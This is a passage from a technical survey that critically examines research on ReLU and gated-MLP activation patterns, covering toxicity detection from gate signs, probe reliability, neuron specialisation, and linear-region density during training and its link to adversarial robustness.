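Balestriero and colleagues also argue that layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector before it enters the MLP, does not affect exactness. Rescaling leaves the gate signs unchanged, so the partition does not change either. But the rescaling is not affine. If it brings every vector to the same length, (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same vector, whereas a linear map would keep the second twice as long as the first.

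The share of positive gates is an exact count, and the distances are exact distances in the MLP's input space. Both measurements describe the arrangement of the gates, not pieces on which the model is affine. Only experiments can show whether they help detect toxicity.

### The headline result

The toxic texts in the main test included comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia discussion comments that human raters labelled for toxicity. Balestriero and colleagues also created toxic texts by inserting a toxic sentence at a random position in each of 20,000 passages from the Pile text collection. The sentences came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of statements about minority groups. The harmless texts included the original Pile passages and about 15,000 questions from Dolly, a collection of instructions and questions.

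The toxicity detectors were simple classifiers trained on the features, with the language models left unchanged. One version used logistic regression on features from all layers. A faster version used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 21 features from the first three layers. Both were compared with six toxicity classifiers that anyone can download.

| Detector | AUROC | Seconds per text |
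|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B features, all layers | 99.18% | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B features, all layers | 98.45% | 0.066 |
| Llama2-7B features, three layers | 94.68% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B features, three layers | 93.73% | 0.006 |
| s-nlp | 82.08% | 0.008 |
| ToxRoberta | 79.87% | 0.017 |
| citizenlab | 78.38% | 0.005 |
| martin-ha | 73.57% | 0.005 |
| nicholasKluge | 73.48% | 0.008 |
| unitary | 65.20% | 0.008 |

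For the three-layer version with Llama2-7B, the main text reports 95.68%, but the table reports 94.68%. The main text also reports a 12.6-point lead over the best existing classifier, which matches the table's figure.

The signal does not depend on safety training. Llama2-7B had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and to refuse harmful requests. Features from Mistral-7B, which had not gone through RLHF, worked almost as well.

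### Recognising the source

The same features also identify where a text comes from. Balestriero and colleagues used seven sources, including computer code, legal documents, patents, maths exercises and harmless Jigsaw comments. Logistic regression on Mistral-7B's features reached an AUROC of at least 98.68% for every source. With Llama2-7B's features, it reached 99.33% for the Jigsaw comments and 100% for the maths exercises.

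The classifier worked well with very few labels. In one version, only 1% of its training texts had labels, and it learned from the rest without them. The training set contained 148 maths exercises, so on average one or two of them had a label. AUROC for maths was still 99.31% with Llama2-7B.

Almost any single feature from the first few layers was enough for this task, though the minimum distance to a boundary worked slightly less well than the others. Balestriero and colleagues expected maths to be easy to identify because of its tokens, and the same may apply to other sources. In an early layer, a token's gate signs probably depend largely on the token itself. If they depended on nothing else, the mean share for a text would be an average of fixed values, one per token, much like a weighted word count. Code and patents use different words, so their averages would differ even if the model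 captured the meaning of neither.

### What a detector could learn from the source alone

An appendix table repeats the toxicity test with harmless Jigsaw comments among the non-toxic texts. According to its caption, the headline test left these comments out, but the main text lists them as part of that test. The caption is probably right, because the same features and the same kind of classifier reached 99.18% in one test and only 89.80% in the other.

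If the caption is right, every Jigsaw comment in the headline test was toxic, so a detector could flag these comments just by recognising that they came from Wikipedia discussions. Suppose a detector that never checks for toxicity gives every Jigsaw comment the highest score, every Pile passage a middle score and every Dolly question the lowest. Suppose also that there are 20,000 toxic comments, the same as the number of altered passages.

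The toxic comments outrank all the harmless texts, so they score 100%. The altered passages outrank the 15,000 questions but tie with the 20,000 original passages. Counting each tie as half a win, they score (15 + 20/2)/35, or about 71%. The average is about 86%, which would beat all six downloaded classifiers.

Knowing a passage's source would not be enough to reach 99.18%, because the source does not help tell an altered passage from an original one. With the same numbers, pairs of one altered and one original passage make up 29% of all comparisons. The features must have ranked at least 97% of these pairs correctly, even if they made no mistakes on the others.

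That is a substantial result, and using the same passages with and without a toxic sentence balanced the sources well. But the inserted sentence differs from its surroundings in more than toxicity. A conversational remark in the middle of a patent or a computer program would stand out even if it were harmless. Since the minimum and maximum shares can depend on a single token, a short passage that doesn't fit the rest of the text may be enough to change them. Inserting harmless sentences in the same way would test this. ToxiGen contains harmless statements about the same groups, which could match the toxic ones in topic and style.

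### Adding the harmless comments

The appendix table gives the following AUROCs for the version with harmless Jigsaw comments.

| Classifier and share of training labels | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all labels | 89.80% | 88.14% |
| Logistic regression, 20% | 89.35% | 87.22% |
| Logistic regression, 5% | 87.82% | 85.15% |
| Random forest, all labels | 89.15% | 87.76% |
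| Random forest, 20% | 78.94% | 73.77% |
| Random forest, 5% | 71.50% | 67.96% |

With Llama2-7B and logistic regression, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises about twelvefold, from 0.82% to 10.2%. Logistic regression performs almost as well with fewer labels, so more training data would probably not reduce the difference much.

Even in this harder test, a detector could benefit from knowing the source. Balestriero and colleagues list about 201,000 harmless Jigsaw comments for the source task. If the toxicity test used all of them, they would make up 85% of the non-toxic texts. A detector that knew only the source would then do best by ranking Pile passages as most likely to be toxic, followed by Jigsaw comments and then Dolly questions. It would rank altered passages above almost all the harmless texts, because most of those would be Jigsaw comments. With 20,000 toxic comments, its AUROC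 would be about 72%.

Balestriero and colleagues offer another explanation for the weaker separation in this data. They believe many of the comments labelled harmless are toxic, and they print five that their classifier flagged. Some are plainly abusive, but others are debatable, such as "Duke won the championship. Keep crying, hater." and a question asking an editor what is wrong with them.

Wrong labels would lower the measured AUROC, but about 19% of the texts in the non-toxic set would have to be toxic to bring it down from 99.18% to 89.80%. This estimate assumes that the detector's true AUROC is still 99.18%, and that a toxic text that raters wrongly labelled harmless is as likely to rank above a correctly labelled toxic text as below it. Five examples selected by the classifier itself cannot support an error rate that high. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the harmless comments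 are the only non-toxic texts that resemble the toxic comments in source and style.

### Comments from one source

The Jigsaw dataset on its own is a better test because all the texts are Wikipedia comments. Raters marked six kinds of toxicity, and a comment could have several labels. Balestriero and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features from each model. The next table shows the AUROC of the classifiers trained on Llama2-7B's features.

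| Label | 2% of training labels | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 81.82% | 87.32% | 88.49% |
| Severely toxic | 82.31% | 91.49% | 96.29% |
| Obscene | 83.18% | 89.38% | 91.02% |
| Threat | 65.53% | 75.81% | 91.87% |
| Insult | 81.63% | 88.95% | 90.79% |
| Identity-based hate | 71.24% | 84.85% | 91.20% |
| Average | 77.62% | 86.30% | 91.61% |

These results are strong evidence that the features contain information about toxicity, or something that accompanies it, within one kind of text. Mistral-7B gave a similar average of 91.76% with all labels. But for the general "toxic" label, the detector ranked more than one in nine pairs wrongly, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the headline test.

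Part of the result may still reflect traits that accompany toxicity rather than toxicity itself. If early layers give each token a fairly constant share of positive gates, the features could be responding to swear words and slurs. Abusive comments may also be shorter than other comments or contain more capital letters. Comparing the result with a classifier that uses only the count of each word and the comment's length would show how much the gates add.

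### Text length

Several of the seven features depend on the text's length, even if nothing else changes. As tokens are added, a minimum taken over them can never rise, and a maximum can never fall. In the earlier example with 11,008 random distances, the nearest boundary was about 0.0001 away for one token. For a text of 1,000 independent tokens, the smallest of these distances would average about 0.0000001. The fifth feature would then be roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens.

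Length could reveal the source, since Dolly questions are usually much shorter than legal documents or code files. Balestriero and colleagues cut off texts at 1,024 tokens in the source experiments, which limits the range but still leaves large differences in length. A toxic insertion also makes a passage slightly longer. Researchers could remove this confound by cutting all texts to the same length or comparing only texts of similar length.

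### The downloaded classifiers

The test was harder for the six existing classifiers than for the new detectors. Balestriero and colleagues trained their detectors on examples from the same mix of sources as the test, while the other classifiers were trained on different data, which for most of them was online comments. The s-nlp model, for example, was trained on about two million examples from three Jigsaw datasets. Such training data contains few patents with a single offensive sentence in the middle.

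Their six scores, which range from 65% to 82%, fit this explanation. With equal numbers of toxic comments and altered passages, a classifier that ranked every toxic comment above every harmless text but did no better than chance on the altered passages would have an AUROC of 75%. Many classifiers of this type also process only the first 512 tokens or so, so they would miss a sentence inserted later.

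The comparison therefore shows that these classifiers perform poorly on this dataset. To find out whether gate features are better for detecting toxicity, researchers would need to train an ordinary text classifier on the same examples, or test the gate features on a dataset that neither kind of detector was trained on.

AUROC can also overstate a detector's practical value. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) point out that leading detectors catch few toxic prompts when only a few false alarms are allowed. This matters because toxic prompts are rare in practice. They also developed a detector that, like one based on gate features, uses information taken directly from the language model already running to answer the prompt.

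### Probes on full hidden states

The seven features discard almost everything in a layer, which might explain their mistakes. Probes on full hidden states, the complete vectors that a model passes from layer to layer, avoid this loss but can learn the same kinds of shortcut. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined probes that detect malicious prompts in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each probe was a support vector machine that took the last token's vector in the last layer as input.

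The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmless and one malicious. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on new datasets. They trained the probes in the table on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and malicious prompts from the dataset in the second column. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious ones.

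| Model | Malicious training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The Gemma probe in the first row classified every HarmBench prompt as harmless. Its malicious training examples were mostly questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions, so a probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would fail this way. These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so a probe could do badly on them and still score malicious prompts higher than harmless ones on average, which AUROC would show.

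Three further experiments support the idea that the probes relied on surface patterns. In the first, a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, reached accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, when training and test data came from the same datasets. These counts were nearly enough to separate the datasets, so the probes' high accuracy in this setting was weak evidence that they had detected harmful intent.

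Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became a request about bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with AdvBench as its malicious dataset, classified only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to 96.0%, although the meaning stayed the same.

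The third used harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these.

These probes detect malicious requests, not toxic language, and they read a single vector instead of gate signs. Their results show that near-perfect accuracy on a mix of datasets can disappear when either the source or the phrasing changes, even for a probe that uses the full hidden state, but they don't show that gate features would fail in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues' main test has the same weakness, since its classifiers were trained and tested on the same sources. Replacing the toxic sentences with harmless ones of the same form, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a direct check.

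### Layers or single neurons

The gate features summarise whole layers, which may make them more stable than any one neuron. *Redefining Experts* (2025) found that features aggregated over a layer were more robust signals of toxicity than single neurons on Jigsaw and on ToxiCN, a collection of Chinese texts. It also criticises earlier methods that reduce toxic output by changing individual neurons, because their effects are unstable and depend on context.

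Averaging across neurons can make a summary more stable by reducing the effect of single neurons' quirks, but it loses their individual meanings. Research on ReLU language models gives examples of these meanings.

### Neurons that detect words

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The models' MLPs use ordinary ReLU neurons without gates. The researchers recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, using more than 5 million tokens of text for most experiments.

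Some neurons in the first half of the models detected particular words. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, it was on at least 95% of the times each of them appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of the times it was on. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Each layer of this model had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered different tokens, so the total exceeded 10,000.

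Voita and colleagues then examined how these neurons affect the model's prediction of the next token. When a neuron is on, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its output, to the token's hidden state. They compared each neuron's vector with the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary. The "weather" detector made words such as "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next and "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of token detectors suppressed the tokens that triggered them.

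For these neurons, a single bit has a clear meaning, which depends on which neuron it comes from. In the 66-billion-parameter model, one neuron detects "weather" and another detects "school". Counting the active neurons would lose this distinction.

A token detector makes the token easy to identify from one bit, but it adds no information, since the model already receives the token as input. Voita and colleagues found similar neurons for sequences of two or three tokens. These neurons combine information from several positions, although attention may already have brought that information together before it reached them.

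Many other neurons never switched on. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% stayed off across more than 20 million tokens, perhaps because they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. In the second half of the models' layers, almost every neuron switched on at least once. The share of active neurons on ordinary text could never exceed 30% in those earlier layers, so the range of the count would differ from layer to layer.

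Unlike the other OPT models, the version with 350 million weights had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens. It applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others apply it before. A small design choice can therefore change what on/off states mean, so results from OPT may not hold for Llama2 or Mistral.

Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose state depends on a token's position in the text. They measured this dependence with mutual information, which is zero if a neuron's state is unrelated to position, and selected neurons that scored above 0.05. For comparison, a neuron that is on in the same half of the positions whatever the text scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons switched on and off over regular ranges of positions, shifted from one neuron to the next, and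 together covered all 2,048 positions.

Positional neurons could also make counts of active neurons depend on text length. If 5% of a layer's neurons were on only for the first 100 tokens, they would add 5 percentage points to the average share of active neurons in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.5 points in a text of 1,000. Llama2 encodes position differently from OPT, so its gates may not behave like this. Researchers could check by measuring each gate's sign at different positions across unrelated texts, as Voita and colleagues did for OPT's neurons.

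## Counting linear regions around data during training

An input's code does not show how many other linear regions are nearby. Researchers have counted these regions to track how training changes a network, and to predict how well it will generalise and how easily an attacker could fool it.

### Three ways to measure density

In the three-neuron network, suppose an input moves from (0, 0.7) to (1, 0.7). Along this segment the pre-activations are x1 − 0.7, x1 − 0.3 and −0.1. The code starts as 000, changes to 010 at x1 = 0.3 and to 110 at x1 = 0.7. The segment has length 1 and crosses two boundaries, so the density is two transitions per unit length. Black and colleagues used a similar measure to compare images from the same class and from different classes.

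One way to find transitions is to compute the code at many closely spaced points and add up the Hamming distances between neighbours. In a deep network, this misses any neuron that switches on and off again between two points. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) instead calculate the distance to the next boundary. For example, moving right from (0, 0.7) raises h1 and h2 by 1 per unit and leaves h3 unchanged. The first neuron would switch after 0.7 and the second after 0.3, so the next boundary is 0.3 away. The algorithm steps just past it, recalculates the slopes for the new region and repeats.

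A second measure is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary in any direction. For the point (0, 0.7), the nearest boundary is the third neuron's, which lies 0.1 above it. The horizontal segment never crosses that boundary. The stochastic diameter of He and colleagues instead measures how far a region extends in one random direction.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count the neuron boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood around an input. They choose P random directions at right angles to each other and, along each, place a point at distance r on either side of the input. They then count the neurons that are on for some of these 2P points and off for others. For the next layer, they repeat the count using the current layer's outputs for the same points. In most experiments, P is 25 and r is 0.005.

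The count depends on the radius. Around (0.5, 0.7), with one horizontal and one vertical direction, a radius of 0.05 gives a count of 0, 0.15 gives 1 and 0.25 gives 3. Deeper layers also distort the neighbourhood, so the count is only approximate there. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed low for radii up to 0.014. For a small MNIST network, Humayun and colleagues compared their counts with the exact numbers of regions around 500 training images at 20 stages of training, and the two changed similarly.

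### Why not count every region

For any network with one hidden layer, the number of regions in the whole input space depends only on the number of neurons and inputs, except in special cases. So training could move every boundary towards the data or away from it without changing the total.

The number of linear regions in a deep network can vary, but its possible range is too wide to be useful. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) note that a network with N neurons can have from one region, if all weights and biases are zero, up to a limit of 2^N. They describe a known construction that uses 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, so 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the construction's weights and biases removes most of the linear pieces, so the maximum is a poor guide to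 typical networks.

Computing the total is also hard. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) points out that the number of steps needed to check every possible string of states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 300 neurons, there are about 2 × 10^90 strings.

### The average at initialisation

Hanin and Rolnick derive the expected density for a network with random weights and biases. Write a neuron's pre-activation as z(x) − b, where b is its threshold. As the input moves a short distance dx along a line, z changes by |z'|dx, and the neuron switches if b lies in the range that z passes through. If b has probability density ρ, this happens with probability |z'| ρ(z) dx. Adding up all neurons gives the expected amount of boundary in a set K of inputs:

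Σ ∫ E[‖∇z(x)‖ ρ(z(x)) 1(z is connected at x)] dx.

The integral runs over K. The amount of boundary is a number of points when there is one input and a length when there are two. The last factor is 1 if a path of active neurons leads from the neuron to the output, and 0 otherwise, because a boundary that does not affect the output does not separate two linear pieces.

The theorem assumes that the weights have a joint probability density and that the biases have a joint density conditional on the weights, so it doesn't cover networks whose biases all start at zero.

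Suppose each of 1,000 neurons has a gradient of length 1 along a segment of length 1, and each threshold has density 0.5 over the range that z covers. If all the neurons are connected to the output, we expect 500 transitions, whether the neurons form one layer or ten. The formula adds the neurons' contributions, so the layers don't multiply the number of regions here, contrary to a common intuition.

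Depth can still matter through the gradients. If weights and biases are independent, Hanin and Rolnick bound the expected boundary per unit volume by

2 C_grad C_bias N,

where C_grad bounds the average gradient length and C_bias the density of the thresholds. For standard random weights, C_grad is C exp(C Σ 1/n_j), where n_j is the width of layer j and C is a constant. With C = 1, ten layers of 100 neurons give a factor of 1.1, while 100 layers of ten neurons give about 22,000. Under the same conditions, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by C_grad C_bias N.

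The two researchers later extended the result to the number of regions itself. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the expected number of regions for n inputs and N > n neurons grows no faster than (TN)^n/n!, where T depends on the network's parameters. This is far below 2^N when n is small, and similar for deep and shallow networks.

### What happened on MNIST

Hanin and Rolnick tested their theory on networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The number of regions along a line through the origin and a training digit started close to the number of neurons. It dipped early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs.

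Before training, however, these lines show little about the regions near the digits. The biases started with a standard deviation of 0.001, so with the random weights used, half of the first layer's boundaries should cross such a line within about 0.02 of the origin. A typical digit is about 9 from the origin.

The distance measurements used points closer to the data. For 10,000 random points with the same average and variance as the training images, the mean distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, or 0.002 to 0.008 for N = 192 neurons. The distance first grew and then shrank. Training and test images gave similar results.

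In a network with three layers of 64 neurons, a square in the plane through three digit images contained on the order of 192², or about 37,000, regions. The upper limit for the whole input space is 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that regions may expand while the network learns general patterns and contract while it memorises individual images.

### Predicting generalisation

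If a simpler function generalises better, networks with fewer transitions near the data should make fewer errors on new images. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this on fully connected networks. They joined horizontally shifted copies of each test image into a closed path and counted transitions between about a million points along it to measure how often the affine map changes. To measure how steeply the output changes within a region, they also computed the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of squared derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels.

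They first compared inputs near the training data with inputs far from it, using 20-layer networks trained on MNIST. They moved an input around an ellipse through three training digits. Both measures dropped near the digits and were lower when the three digits belonged to the same class. On random ellipses, which pass far from any digit, the measures stayed roughly constant.

They then compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in one setting: correct or random labels, training with or without altered copies of the images, the activation function, or small batches versus the full dataset at each step. In all four comparisons, the setting with the smaller gap between training and test accuracy had the lower Jacobian norm. That setting also had fewer transitions, except in the comparison of batch sizes.

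The number of transitions did not reliably predict generalisation when the networks differed in size. Among 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, the Jacobian norm correlated strongly with the accuracy gap, but the number of transitions generally did not. A larger network has more neurons that can switch, and larger networks often generalised better.

The Jacobian norm also reflects confidence. Novak and colleagues show that, for the correct class, it is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that class. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A confidently wrong answer can therefore have as low a norm as a confidently right one, and some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images. Derivatives of the raw class scores predicted test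 performance less well, so part of the norm's predictive power comes from converting scores to probabilities.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that different optimisation techniques led to completely different linear regions, even when the networks had similar accuracy. They examined properties such as the largest sphere that fits inside a region and the directions of its boundaries.

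### Boundaries that barely change the function

A transition count counts every boundary equally. On the segment from (0, 0.7) to (1, 0.7), the output's slope is 0, then 2, then 3. Suppose we replace the second neuron with ten neurons that each have a tenth of its output weight, and spread their boundaries evenly between x1 = 0.29 and x1 = 0.31. The segment now has 11 transitions instead of two, but the function barely changes.

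Gamba and colleagues propose a measure called absolute deviation that avoids this. They draw a straight line between the outputs at the two ends of a segment and add up the gap between this line and the network's output. In the example, the output rises from 0 to 1.7 and the deviation is 0.315. Splitting the neuron into ten changes the deviation by less than 0.0001.

They compared the two measures in ResNet-18 networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Once the networks were large enough to fit the training labels, wider ones made fewer test errors. Absolute deviation also fell with width, while the density of regions kept rising. This is strong evidence against using density to compare the complexity of networks of different sizes.

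The objection is weaker for a single network during training, because the number of neurons stays the same. But training can still make neighbouring affine maps more or less alike without changing the number of boundaries. Novak and colleagues recognised that adding up the changes in slope would measure curvature better, but they counted transitions instead, partly because the sum takes much more computation.

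### A late fall in density

Some networks start to generalise long after fitting their training data, which researchers call grokking. Humayun and colleagues report a similar delay in robustness to adversarial images. They trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. The density of linear regions around the digits first fell, then rose, and fell again after about 10,000 steps. Accuracy on adversarial images began to improve at around the same time.

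With 200 images per step, 10,000 steps are 2,000 passes through the training data. Hanin and Rolnick stopped after 20 passes through a dataset, so the dip and rebound they saw may correspond to the first fall and the rise.

The delay also occurred in convolutional networks. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 started to become robust after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy on adversarial images nearly matched its accuracy on ordinary ones.

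The final fall in density on MNIST occurred around random points as well as around training and test images. Humayun and colleagues calculated the exact regions in planes through the input space and found that the boundaries between regions had gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network, two squares at the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two squares of the same size away from it contained 32,018 and 33,273. These counts come from only four squares, in a network whose initial weights were eight times their usual size to induce grokking.

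A boundary can move away from an image without changing the image's code. If the third neuron's boundary moves from 0.2 to 0.5 below the point (2, 1), the point's code stays 111. So codes can settle early in training, as Srivastava and colleagues observed, while the density around the images keeps changing.

Humayun and colleagues created the adversarial images with projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient in small steps while limiting the change to each pixel. This attack can fail simply because the gradient is very small, as Athalye and colleagues found in several defences. Robustness to Auto-Attack, a stronger combination of attacks, also increased late in training, so vanishing gradients are less likely to explain the whole improvement.

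### What changes the timing

The next table lists how changes to the training set-up affected the late gain in robustness.

| Change | Data and network | Late gain in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
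| Same increase, but with random labels | MNIST, fully connected | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MNIST, fully connected | Later |
| Adding batch normalisation | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a smaller network | Absent or much later |

The gain came earlier with more correctly labelled images and later with more randomly labelled ones. Humayun and colleagues explain that random labels give the network more to memorise, which prolongs the rise in density.

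Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's average pre-activation over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Before any learned shift, this places the neuron's boundary where its average squared distance to the batch is smallest. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, region density kept rising, with no final fall. This exception to the "always" in the paper's title matters because, as Humayun and colleagues say, modern, high-performing networks almost universally use batch normalisation.

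The choice of radius can also affect the result. In the shallowest MNIST network, the final fall appeared with a large radius but not with a small one, but Humayun and colleagues report similar trends for large and small radii in other tests. Comparing datasets is harder because the count also depends on the scale of the inputs. If we multiply all pixel values by 255 and divide the first layer's weights by 255, the network's answers stay the same, but its boundaries are 255 times further apart. A neighbourhood of the same radius would then contain far fewer boundaries.

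### Transformers

Humayun and colleagues also tested two transformers, counting sign changes only in the MLP layers. These layers use GELU, so they have no exact linear regions. In a transformer that learned modular addition, the density of sign changes around the data fell as the model began to generalise.

The other model had 12 layers and predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. Its density started to fall before test accuracy peaked and kept falling while the model became robust to small changes in its token vectors. Maps of a plane through three training points showed high density near the points after 197 steps. After 372,759 steps, the high-density areas were away from the points, especially in deeper layers. Both models learned narrow tasks, so the results are weak evidence about large language models trained on varied text.

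### Density, rank and gradients

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, developed a theory to explain such findings. They needed a density at a single input, but a small enough ball around an input almost never contains a boundary. They therefore add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and calculate the expected amount of boundary per unit volume around the input. Averaging over the data gives the local complexity, LC:

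LC ≈ Σ E[‖∇z(x)‖ ρ(z(x)) 1(z is connected at x)].

This is the earlier formula for random networks, except that ρ is now the density of a trained bias plus noise. The result depends on σ. In the three-neuron network, σ = 0.1 gives densities of 0.54 at (2, 1) and 3.95 at (0.5, 0.7). With σ = 1, they are 0.81 and 1.50.

The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. If we multiply the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the output weights by 10, the outputs and boundaries stay the same. But with σ = 1, the densities change from 0.81 to 0.54 and from 1.50 to 3.95. LC can therefore change during training because the weights grow or shrink, even if no boundary moves.

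Patel and Montúfar assume a ReLU network with one output and data from a bounded region, and they require that crossing any boundary changes the slope. Their first result concerns the local rank LR of each layer, the number of independent directions in which small changes to the input can move the layer's pre-activations. For some constant K,

LC ≤ K Σ √LR,

where the sum runs over the layers. A network that compresses its inputs into few dimensions thus has a lower limit on its density. The paper gives K as n₀ C_bias C_grad, where n₀ is the number of inputs, C_bias = 1/(σ√(2π)), and C_grad bounds the length of every neuron's gradient. This seems too small for wide layers. With one input and 100 neurons that all have gradient 1 and boundaries close to the data, LC is near 100 C_bias, but the layer's rank is only 1. K would have to grow with the width as well.

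Another inequality links density to the average length of the output's gradient, TV:

TV ≤ (C_max / Lc)(LC + error terms).

Here L is the number of layers, c is a constant that depends on the noise, and C_max is the most that the layers after any given layer can amplify a change. A low density therefore implies small gradients only if the later layers do not amplify changes strongly.

Small gradients make it harder for small input changes to alter a network's answer, but Patel and Montúfar prove a guarantee only for networks with a single input. No adversarial example exists within distance ε of a point if its score is more than γ above the decision threshold, the data density nearby is at least c_ε, and TV ≤ c_ε γ. For example, if γ = 2 and c_ε = 0.5, TV must be at most 1. A network that takes images could have a low average gradient and still be steep in a few directions.

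In an experiment with 1,000 MNIST digits and initial weights twice their usual size, LC and TV fell together late in training, and robustness increased. LC was typically lower with stronger weight decay, which fits another of Patel and Montúfar's bounds, based on the size of the weights. But Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay could speed up or delay the final fall on CIFAR-10. Patel and Montúfar also saw more complicated relationships between density, rank and gradients in some settings, and leave a detailed theory of how density changes during training as an open problem.

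### Enlarging regions on purpose

The density of linear regions and robustness can change together during training without one causing the other, since both may result from the output becoming flatter around the data. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) instead trains networks to have larger linear regions around the training points.

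The method uses d_B, the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region, and d_D, the distance to where the decision boundary would be if the region's affine map applied everywhere. No change smaller than both distances can alter the predicted class. If d_D is the smaller one, it is also the exact size of the smallest change that can alter the class.

At (2, 1), the three-neuron network outputs 3x1 − 1.2 = 4.8, and d_B is 0.2. If a competing class has a fixed score of 4.5, d_D is 0.3/3 = 0.1, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. If the competing score is 3, d_D is 1.8/3 = 0.6, which is also the true distance, but the guarantee covers only 0.2 because the affine map may change beyond that. The small region therefore limits the guarantee to a third of the true distance.

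During training, Croce and colleagues add a penalty for each input:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances at which the penalty stops, and d_D is negative for a misclassified input. With both constants at 0.5 and a competing score of 3, the penalty at (2, 1) is 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Training can remove this penalty by increasing the distance to the nearest region boundary from 0.2 to 0.5. In practice, the method averages the penalty over several of the nearest boundaries and gradually reduces how many it includes.

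They tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. It gave better upper and lower bounds on the error rate under attack than adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Its test error and robustness were comparable to or better than those of the best existing methods. On some datasets, they could calculate the exact smallest change that would cause a misclassification for up to 99% of test images.

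Part of this improvement is that researchers can prove more about the networks. Many certification methods work well only if most neurons keep the same state when the input changes slightly, so larger regions make a network easier to certify even if it is no harder to attack. Adversarial training alone often produced networks for which these methods could prove nothing useful. But the lower bound on the error rate, which is established by successful attacks, also fell, so the networks probably became harder to fool too.

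Larger regions alone would not make a classifier robust. A linear classifier has one region that fills the whole input space, yet an image can still be very close to its decision boundary. Croce and colleagues also found that penalising only the distance to the decision boundary did not produce good robustness guarantees. The experiment therefore supports enlarging regions together with the margin around each image, but it does not show that the late fall in density causes robustness in ordinary training.
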